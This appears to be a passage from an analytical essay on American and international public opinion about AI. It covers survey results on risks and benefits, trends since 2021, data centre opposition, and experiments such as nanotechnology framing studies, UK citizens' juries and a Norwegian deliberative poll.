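Annenberg asked about AI's impact on 13 areas over two rounds of its survey. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 41 percentage points. Negative expectations led by 47 points for jobs and 63 points for privacy. Counting areas would not give a sensible verdict on AI, because the result depends on which areas are included. A list with several kinds of scientific research and only one question about life online would have looked much more favourable.

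Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll were almost evenly divided on AI in health care, with 45% expecting more harm than good and 43% more good than harm. The answers may have been less favourable than those on medical research because health care is broader and includes treatment and insurance. If AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% would want both AI and a human to read theirs, 14% only a human and 3% only AI.

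Since 84% of respondents wanted AI involved in reading scans and 45% expected it to do more harm than good in health care, at least 29% must have given both answers. That is nearly two-thirds of those who expected more harm than good. A politician who kept AI out of hospitals because of their overall view would deny most of them something they want.

### What "equal" can mean

People may choose the middle answer because they are ambivalent, indifferent, or uncertain what AI's effects will be. Uncertainty is probably only part of the explanation, because when the Pew Research Center asked about AI's impact on society and offered "not sure" as an answer, 13% chose it and another 31% still said the impact would be equally positive and negative. Pew's question about concern and excitement has no "not sure" option, so its middle group of 37% may include more people who are unsure.

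In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 37% of respondents who had used AI many times in the past month expected its positive and negative effects to be equal, and 5% were not sure. Among those who had not used it at all, 22% expected equal effects and 15% were not sure. This also suggests that "equal" is not mainly a way of saying "I don't know". If it were, the people with the least experience would probably choose it most.

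Asking about concern and excitement separately helps to tell ambivalence from indifference. In March, 35% of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents were very or somewhat excited about AI, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both, and the share could be as high as 35% if everyone who was excited was also concerned. Only 18% were not concerned, so at most 18% were neither excited nor concerned.

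Indifference therefore can't account for most of the middle group in Pew's survey, unless the two samples were very different. But the exact proportions of ambivalent and indifferent people matter to anyone trying to change opinions. News about AI might push an ambivalent person either way by making the benefits or the harms seem greater, while an indifferent person might not read it.

### Do high perceived risks go with low perceived benefits?

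In 2025, Pew asked Americans to rate the risks and the benefits of AI for society separately, which makes it possible to test whether people see AI as all good or all bad. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57% rated the risks as high or very high, 25% rated the benefits as high or very high, and 15% gave high ratings to both. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

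| | Benefits high | Benefits not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks high | 15% | 42% | 57% |
| Risks not high | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| Total | 25% | 75% | 100% |

If the two ratings were unrelated, the share rating both as high would be the product of the two totals:

0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.14

The actual figure, 15%, is almost the same. Among people who rated the benefits as high, 60% also rated the risks as high (15 out of 25), compared with 56% of everyone else (42 out of 75). Knowing that someone saw great benefits in AI would therefore hardly have helped predict whether they saw great risks.

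This is a very different picture from the German survey of 71 scenarios, where people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. If Americans' ratings had been as strongly opposed, only about 6% would have rated both as high. (This assumes that both ratings follow a bell curve.)

Part of the difference may come from reducing each rating to "high" or "not high", which ignores differences among the lower ratings. About 18% of Americans rated the benefits as low. Pew's totals are consistent with all of them having rated the risks as high. If they did, the two ratings would be opposed, but only among people who saw little benefit.

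The table counts people who were unsure as "not high", which also affects the result. If the 11% who were unsure about the risks were also unsure about the benefits, including them would make the two ratings look more similar than they are. Leaving them out would raise the share expected to rate both as high to 18%, compared with an actual share of 17%. The ratings would then be slightly opposed, but far less strongly than in Germany.

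Chance also affects the American figures more than the German one. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people about AI's impact twice, about four months apart, their two answers correlated at only 0.64. Some had probably changed their minds, but others may have wavered between neighbouring answers, and such wavering weakens the correlation between any two ratings. The German figure used each person's average over 15 scenarios, which removes much of this noise.

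The American and German respondents may have had different things in mind. An American rating AI as a whole could think of cancer research when judging its benefits and of fraud when judging its risks, while a German rating the use of AI to hire and fire people had to judge the benefits and risks of that single use. Disliking that use could easily lower the benefit a person saw in it, even if they believed that AI in general brought both great benefits and great risks.

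Pew's table therefore can't rule out a moderate tendency for people who see more risk in AI to see less benefit. But it is clearer evidence against the claim that people see AI as either wholly dangerous or wholly good. People who see it as wholly dangerous would presumably rate its risks high and its benefits low, and only 18% of Americans rated the benefits low. Those who see it as wholly good would presumably do the reverse, and only 6% rated the risks low. So at most 24% can have held one of these views.

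ABC News reports that in the October poll, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it "extremely" good, so over four-fifths chose neither extreme. The strongest feelings were mostly hostile. People with strong feelings are more likely to write to a newspaper or attend a protest, so public opinion may seem more extreme than it is.

### The same effect as a benefit and a harm

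Pew Research Center also asked people to explain their ratings in their own words. Among those who rated the benefits as high, 41% mentioned efficiency, the most common reason. A man in his thirties wrote that AI "takes mundane tasks that often waste talent and effort" and automates them. Another 23% mentioned new abilities, including advances in medicine. A woman in her sixties thought AI could speed up diagnosis, especially in rural areas where patients depend on one doctor's knowledge.

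Among those who rated the risks as high, the most common reason was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships (27%). A woman in her thirties feared that many people would "seek the path of least resistance" and thought that overcoming hardship was "essential to forming our character". The next most common reasons were that AI would make it harder to know what is true (18%), people might be unable to control it (17%), and criminals and others would misuse it (11%).

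The man who welcomed automation and the woman who feared for people's character were both writing about how AI saves effort, but they disagreed about whether the effort was worth keeping. More evidence about how much time AI saves would not settle this, and might strengthen both of their opinions. Asking which kinds of effort they meant would help more. The man may have been thinking of office paperwork and the woman of schoolwork, in which case they could both support AI in offices and restrictions on it in schools.

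Some of the explanations also suggest that people subtract AI's harms before they rate its benefits. About a third of those who rated the benefits as low explained that AI would erode human abilities and connections. This is a harm, so they seem to have judged harms and benefits together. But they made up only about 6% of all Americans, so the habit may not be common.

### How opinion changed from 2021 to 2026

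Pew has asked about concern and excitement once a year since 2021. These are some of the results that McClain and Park report:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: more concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| All adults: equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| All adults: more excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
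| Under 30: more concerned | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 50–64: more concerned | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Almost all of the change among adults in general happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The middle group shrank by ten percentage points in about eight months and has barely changed since. A change in Pew's wording can't explain the 2023 jump, because the new wording gave almost the same result in 2022 as the old wording had in 2021. The 2021 question first explained that AI programs learn tasks such as "recognizing speech or pictures", a harmless description that might have reassured people.

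The smaller middle group doesn't necessarily mean that more people see AI as wholly bad. Pew asks which feeling is stronger, so people can be quite excited about AI and still count as more concerned than excited. For example, if someone's concern rises from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale while their excitement stays at 6, they move from the middle group to the concerned group.

The overall trend has been flat since 2023 because large changes in different age groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Among young adults, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026, and the share choosing the middle answer has fallen from about half in 2022 to about a third.

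Gallup found a similar shift when it asked a different question. Among adults under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. In Pew's surveys, overall concern hardly changed over those years. Perhaps people became more familiar with AI's uses without becoming less worried about where it might lead.

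It is unclear why young adults have become so negative. Their growing fear of job losses is one plausible reason. They have also become more suspicious of companies. Gallup found that the share who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year. Inexperience is an unlikely reason, since most young adults use chatbots. McClain and Park note that young adults are as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as to think they help it.

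Which age group is most negative about AI depends on the question. In Pew's latest survey, people over 65 were slightly more likely to be mainly concerned about AI (59%, compared with 55% of those under 30). Quinnipiac University pollsters found almost no difference between generations when they asked about day-to-day life. Annenberg found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those over 65. Young people may see more uses for AI in their own lives than older people do, but be more pessimistic about the country's future.

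### Opinion in other countries

People in many other countries are more positive about AI than Americans are. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 59% of people across the countries surveyed in 2025 said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. But 52% said these products made them nervous. At least 11% must have given both answers, so approval and anxiety seem to coexist outside the United States too.

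People in Indonesia and China were among the most favourable towards AI, while people in Japan were among the least likely to agree with the survey's statements. In India, the share of people nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points in one year, the largest rise in any country. The share who were excited also rose slightly, so opinion there seems to have become more mixed rather than simply more pessimistic.

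Trust in government may explain some of the gap in enthusiasm for AI between the United States and other countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Indonesia's share was 76%. Someone who expects officials to prevent the worst abuses can be enthusiastic about AI without ignoring its dangers. But the figures show only that low trust and low enthusiasm occur together in the United States. A general distrust of institutions could cause both.

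The wording of the questions also makes these comparisons uncertain. The global survey asked people whether they agreed with statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If this habit is more common in some countries than in others, it accounts for part of the apparent difference in optimism. The habit would also help explain why so many people agreed both that AI's benefits are greater than its drawbacks and that AI makes them nervous.

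Australians were much more negative about AI when they had to choose a side. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, asked people to weigh AI's potential benefits and risks "on balance", with no middle answer. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% said the risks to society were greater, up from 52% in 2024, while 34% said the benefits were. Americans were somewhat less negative on the similar Ipsos question, with 57% calling AI bad and 42% calling it good.

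The Lowy question may have produced more negative answers because it asks about potential risks. Someone who thinks AI will probably be useful but has a small chance of causing a catastrophe might say that the potential risks outweigh the potential benefits, yet tell a different pollster that AI is good for society. But the wording stayed the same, so it can't explain the 12-point rise. The rise was similar across ages, incomes and education levels, unlike the recent American shift among the young.

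### Slowing AI down or stopping it

Americans seem to prefer slowing AI development to ending it. That was the main finding of a September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which also found optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs. In the same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

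Many people with a favourable view of AI still want it to slow down. In that poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. At least 11% must therefore have given both answers, which is about a third of those who expected more good. They may think that delay would make the benefits more likely, or that avoiding a disaster justifies it.

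Questions about the current pace of AI development give similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. In a February poll by the Pew Research Center, which also let people say they were not sure, 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

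Support for stopping AI development looks much higher when people can't choose a milder option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reports that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proved safe. In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules.

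These results conflict less than they seem to. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of people also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Someone who most wants slow development may still prefer a pause to no restrictions, and will say yes to both if a pollster asks about them separately. To find out which option people prefer, pollsters have to make them choose between the two.

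The policies also differ in what they would stop. A pause that ends when regulators have set safety rules is close to a slowdown, especially if people expect the rules to take months rather than decades. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not affect today's mammogram software. Support for either policy is therefore weak evidence that people want to give up AI's existing benefits.

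### Why people oppose data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, give people a rare chance to act on their opinions of AI, because a town can often refuse permission to build one. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Ipsos found in October that about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them nearby.

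Opinion on local data centres can change separately from opinion on AI overall. Between the two rounds of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the second round, at least 21% of people must have opposed a local data centre without expecting AI to be bad for the country.

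In the second round, 60% of frequent AI users opposed a data centre in their area, almost as many as the 64% of people who never use AI. The two groups differed much more on AI itself, which 29% of frequent users and 54% of non-users expected to be bad for the country. This suggests that people's opposition to data centres doesn't simply reflect their views of AI.

Electricity is probably a large part of the explanation. Data centres use a lot of it, and when a power company builds new lines and plants to supply them, other customers may pay part of the cost. Quinnipiac read opponents three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. All three reasons were local and none was about AI itself, so the answers can't show how many people would oppose a data centre that was silent, used little water and paid for its own power.

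Residents voting on a data centre can only accept or reject the building, even though the same computers might help a hospital read scans and help a criminal write fraudulent emails. Someone who wants AI in hospitals but not in hiring can't express that view in such a vote, or in a poll question that asks only whether AI is good or bad overall.

People can reject a local data centre without giving up the benefits of AI. Suppose a data centre would add $8 a month to every household's electricity bill in a town, and one resident gets services worth $500 a year from AI. Building it would cost the resident $96 a year, but rejecting it probably wouldn't affect those services, because the company would run them from a data centre elsewhere. The resident can sensibly vote no while thinking that AI is good overall.

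If every town voted this way, companies would run short of places to build, and the resident could lose the $500 after all. The shortage would also affect good and bad uses of AI alike. Medical software would have to compete for computing power with advertising and fake videos, and the customers who paid most would get it, even if most people who voted no had wanted hospitals to come first.

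## Tests of whether balanced information improves judgement

Opinion polls record what people think of AI before they have been shown its benefits and harms. Researchers have tested whether balanced information changes those opinions, using short texts, five-day citizens' juries and discussions among random samples of the public. The information made some groups more favourable to AI and left others slightly further apart in their views. It is harder to establish whether anyone's judgement improved, because most of the studies measured opinions and not the reasoning behind them.

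More favourable opinions, more agreement and better reasons are separate outcomes. Suppose ten people rate a hospital's AI system from 1 to 7, and five give it a 2 while the other five give it a 6. If a briefing raises every rating by one point, the group becomes more favourable but stays just as divided. If everyone moves to 4, they agree completely, but the average doesn't change. In both cases, people may have changed their ratings only because the briefing was slanted, which would leave their reasons no better than before.

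### A balanced text that divided its readers

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 online survey of about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). The researchers compared separate groups because people who answer the same question twice may change their answer just to seem open-minded.

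The survey also measured values on two scales. One ran from hierarchical (favouring a society with fixed ranks and roles) to egalitarian. The other ran from individualist (people should look after themselves without interference) to communitarian (society should meet everyone's basic needs). These are the average verdicts:

| | Definition only | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
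| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The text had no effect on average, but hierarchical individualists who read it were 0.16 points more favourable than those who didn't, and egalitarian communitarians who read it were 0.16 points less favourable.

Kahan and colleagues call this polarisation, but the gap was only 0.24 points on a four-point scale, and both groups' averages were above the midpoint of 2.5, on the side of the benefits. If the four types were about equally common, each had fewer than 100 readers, and the researchers used one-tailed tests. The overall difference between hierarchical and egalitarian people was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

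The experiment is more convincing as evidence against the popular hope that people will come to like a new technology as they learn about it. In the group that read only the definition, 81% of people who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the people who knew more were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain that. They tended to be male, better educated and more individualist. The same caution applies to surveys in which heavy users of AI think better of it.

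### Why the same facts might push people apart

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to "cultural cognition", people's tendency to believe that things they admire are beneficial and things they dislike are dangerous. Individualists are slow to believe that nanomaterials are harmful because accepting this would give them a reason to accept more regulation of business. Egalitarians who blame industry for inequality find the same claim easy to believe. When a text describes both benefits and risks, readers can give more credit to whichever suits their values.

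Feelings may be part of this. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier analysis of the same survey by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, found that people's immediate feelings about nanotechnology predicted their judgements of it better than anything else it measured. That fits the affect heuristic, with people's values helping to shape those feelings.

Readers could also have disagreed without anyone making a mistake, because whether benefits "outweigh" risks depends partly on values. Two readers could believe every sentence of the text and still disagree because one cares more about cheaper, better products and the other about privacy. To show that values distort beliefs, the researchers would have needed to ask a factual question, such as how likely nanomaterials are to make people ill.

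*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises two more experiments by the same team. In one, fictional experts made the arguments. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When experts with values like their own appeared on both sides, the views of people with different outlooks moved closer together.

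In the other experiment, the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology the text emphasised. When the text emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit in nanotechnology, and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. The pattern reversed when it emphasised monitoring pollution. Emphasising protection against frightening things, such as biological weapons, made nanotechnology itself seem more dangerous.

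This casts some doubt on how balanced the original text was. Its paragraph on benefits began with a list of consumer products and didn't mention medicine or the environment until the last sentence. According to the team's later finding, this emphasis would have pleased individualists and put off communitarians, so the examples may have caused some of the divergence.

Later research also suggests that such divergence may be unusual. Drawing on many survey experiments, the political scientist Alexander Coppock has argued that people with opposing politics generally respond to the same evidence in the same direction and by similar amounts.

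AI in 2026 is also more familiar to Americans than nanotechnology was in 2006, when over 80% had heard little or nothing about it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 American adults and found that only 35% had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI. A short text probably has less effect on people who already have opinions about a technology and some experience of it.

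### Do headlines about extinction hide everyday harms?

A balanced account of AI has to cover several kinds of harm as well as its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI as a threat to humanity did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about those harms than about catastrophe, and the headlines raised only their concern about catastrophe.

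Worrying about one danger therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The result suggests that a briefing can mention human extinction without making readers less worried about biased software. But the experiments only measured how worried people said they were, and governments and newspapers with limited time or space may still have to choose which danger to focus on.

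Campaigners have studied the same messages to learn which ones raise concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This doesn't establish that people who worry more have judged AI more accurately.

### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

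A citizens' jury gives people much more information than a few paragraphs can, because a small group hears and questions witnesses over several days before voting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

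The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and paid each juror £500. From 451 applicants they chose 36 who roughly matched the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched jurors' opinions to a national survey, and in both groups 64% were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to machines. An independent panel checked the materials for bias.

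Jurors chose between three systems in each of four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that turned on whether an offender was likely to reoffend. The votes of both juries together were:

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below human experts | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
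| B | Equal to human experts | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C | Better than human experts | Almost none | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

At least 25 of the 36 jurors accepted system C for kidney matching and rejected it for criminal justice, so most had no fixed view of AI that doesn't explain its decisions. Some also seem to have weighed explanations against better matches. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors said it was fairly or very important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave one, so at least ten must have given up something they still valued.

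The jurors' reasons help explain why the results differed between settings. Jurors thought a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match, and one group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." In recruitment, they doubted that any job had a single best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them, and an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In the criminal case, they worried that the data were subjective and wanted offenders and officials to be able to discuss the decision.

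These reasons all reflect concern for the person being judged. A more accurate diagnosis helps the patient, but more accurate shortlisting mostly helps the employer and the recruitment agency, and the applicant gets more from an explanation. In criminal justice, accuracy protects the public, while an explanation lets the accused respond.

The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes, as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who had had strokes. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be assessed by them. A witness whom a system had wrongly labelled a future offender might have persuaded some jurors that accuracy matters in criminal justice too.

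The jurors voted on the scenarios only after hearing the evidence, so it's unclear how much the five days changed their minds. Other research suggests they may have started with preferences similar to their final votes. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes surveys in which people read short definitions, made a similar trade-off and put accuracy first. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that the public supports AI in healthcare but opposes it in criminal justice. The juries may have brought out people's reasons more than they changed their preferences.

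Making people choose between accuracy and explanation was important. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 doctors in which 88% preferred AI that explains itself, but nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for explanations. However, the accuracy figures in the juries' scenarios were invented to make the choices clear. In practice, a simple system that people can understand is sometimes just as accurate as a more complex one.

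### A day of discussion in Norway

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, send them a briefing, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024) describes one that Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues held in Norway in June and September 2022 on three possible government uses of AI: deciding where refugees should live, who should get parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work.

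It had a good control group. Of the 207 participants, 118 discussed AI and 89 discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Both groups volunteered for the same kind of event and answered the same questions about AI, so neither the volunteering nor the repeated survey can explain a difference between them. The supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector (2024)* gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7:

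| Use of AI | Discussed AI: before | After | Discussed carbon: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |

Support rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points more among participants who discussed AI than among those who did not, which is a large change for a five-hour event. Parole remained by far the least popular use, so participants did not come to approve of every use of AI.

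Participants also came to agree more with each other, though this result is less clear. The spread of opinion on sick-leave meetings (the standard deviation) shrank by 23% among those who discussed AI and by 6% in the control group. On refugees, it shrank by 11% in the discussion group and grew slightly in the control group. On parole, it shrank by about the same amount in both. With around 100 people in each group, chance could explain some of this, but there is no sign of the overall split that cultural cognition would predict.

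It is unknown whether the participants reasoned better. They rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards, but the survey didn't test it. Somebody who had read a misleading leaflet might also feel better informed.

### Forums on health, work and AI agents

Most of the larger events since then have involved Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helped to develop the method. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum about chatbots that the lab ran with the technology company Meta. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Views converged between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't.

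In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an American poll on AI that makes or informs decisions about people at work, in healthcare and in housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on such systems, including whether the company that develops a system or the one that uses it is legally responsible for it. The topic suits the method because participants could support AI in hospitals and still want strict rules for employers.

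The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on discussions among 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions they became more open to those riskier uses, provided there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. This result is more useful than a rise in average support because a hospital can learn from it what patients would want in return for accepting an agent.

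### Information, time or discussion?

A deliberative poll combines a briefing, experts, discussion and several hours of attention, and the Norwegian experiment tested them all together. The control group shows that not just any discussion would have produced the change, but it can't show whether reading the briefing at home would have been enough.

The nanotechnology experiment and the Norwegian study can't show that short texts divide people and discussion brings them together, because the two studies differed in almost every other way too. The Americans gave one verdict on a whole technology that most of them had barely heard of. The Norwegians judged three specific uses of AI, with an explanation of how officials currently make each decision and what AI would change. People may find it easier to agree about something specific, with or without a discussion.

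Surveying people between the stages would help separate these influences. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation (2026)* describes a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Organisers questioned participants before they had any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after three days of deliberation. Randomly assigning some people to receive only the materials would be better still. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* mentions two earlier experiments, on other subjects, that tested the parts of deliberative polls separately in this way.

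### Who takes part, and who sets the question

The Norwegian organisers drew 24,001 names at random, and fewer than 1% of those people took part. Of those who did, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The researchers didn't weight the results by education. They did weight them by age, sex and county, which made almost no difference. Discussion changed the views of these volunteers, but people unwilling to spend five hours discussing public administration might react differently.

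*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a German experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if they learned that AI would help run it, especially if they saw AI as risky. The Norwegian poll and the 2025 forum on agents both used a Stanford platform with automated help. If invited people knew this, some of the people with the most doubts about AI may have stayed away.

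Consultations that are open to everyone are a good way to collect ideas, but they have a bigger problem. Like polls of volunteers, they can't show how many people share those ideas. When California invited all its residents to give their views on AI in 2026, the strongest support among those who took part was for holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the resources AI uses, and setting rules for where it can be used safely, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities (2026)*.

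The people who choose the question for a public deliberation also limit the possible answers. The 2025 forum on agents, a collaboration with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, was about how companies should develop and deploy agents. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance, but even a perfectly balanced briefing on how to deploy agents leaves little room for the view that companies should wait. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

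### Whether the changes last

None of these studies shows what people thought a month later. The Norwegians answered their second survey at the end of the event, the Americans gave their opinions of nanotechnology within minutes of reading about it, and the British jurors voted while the jury was still sitting. Kahan and colleagues expected opinions to diverge further in ordinary life, where people choose what to read and whom to listen to. But people may instead forget a briefing and return to their earlier views.

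A later survey could also test people's reasoning, which would be more informative than asking whether they still like AI. The organisers could tell the British jurors that system B now matches kidneys as accurately as system C. Jurors who chose C for its accuracy should then switch to B, because it would also give patients a partial explanation. Any who stayed with C would need another reason. Jurors who object to unexplained decisions regardless of the consequences would never have chosen C.
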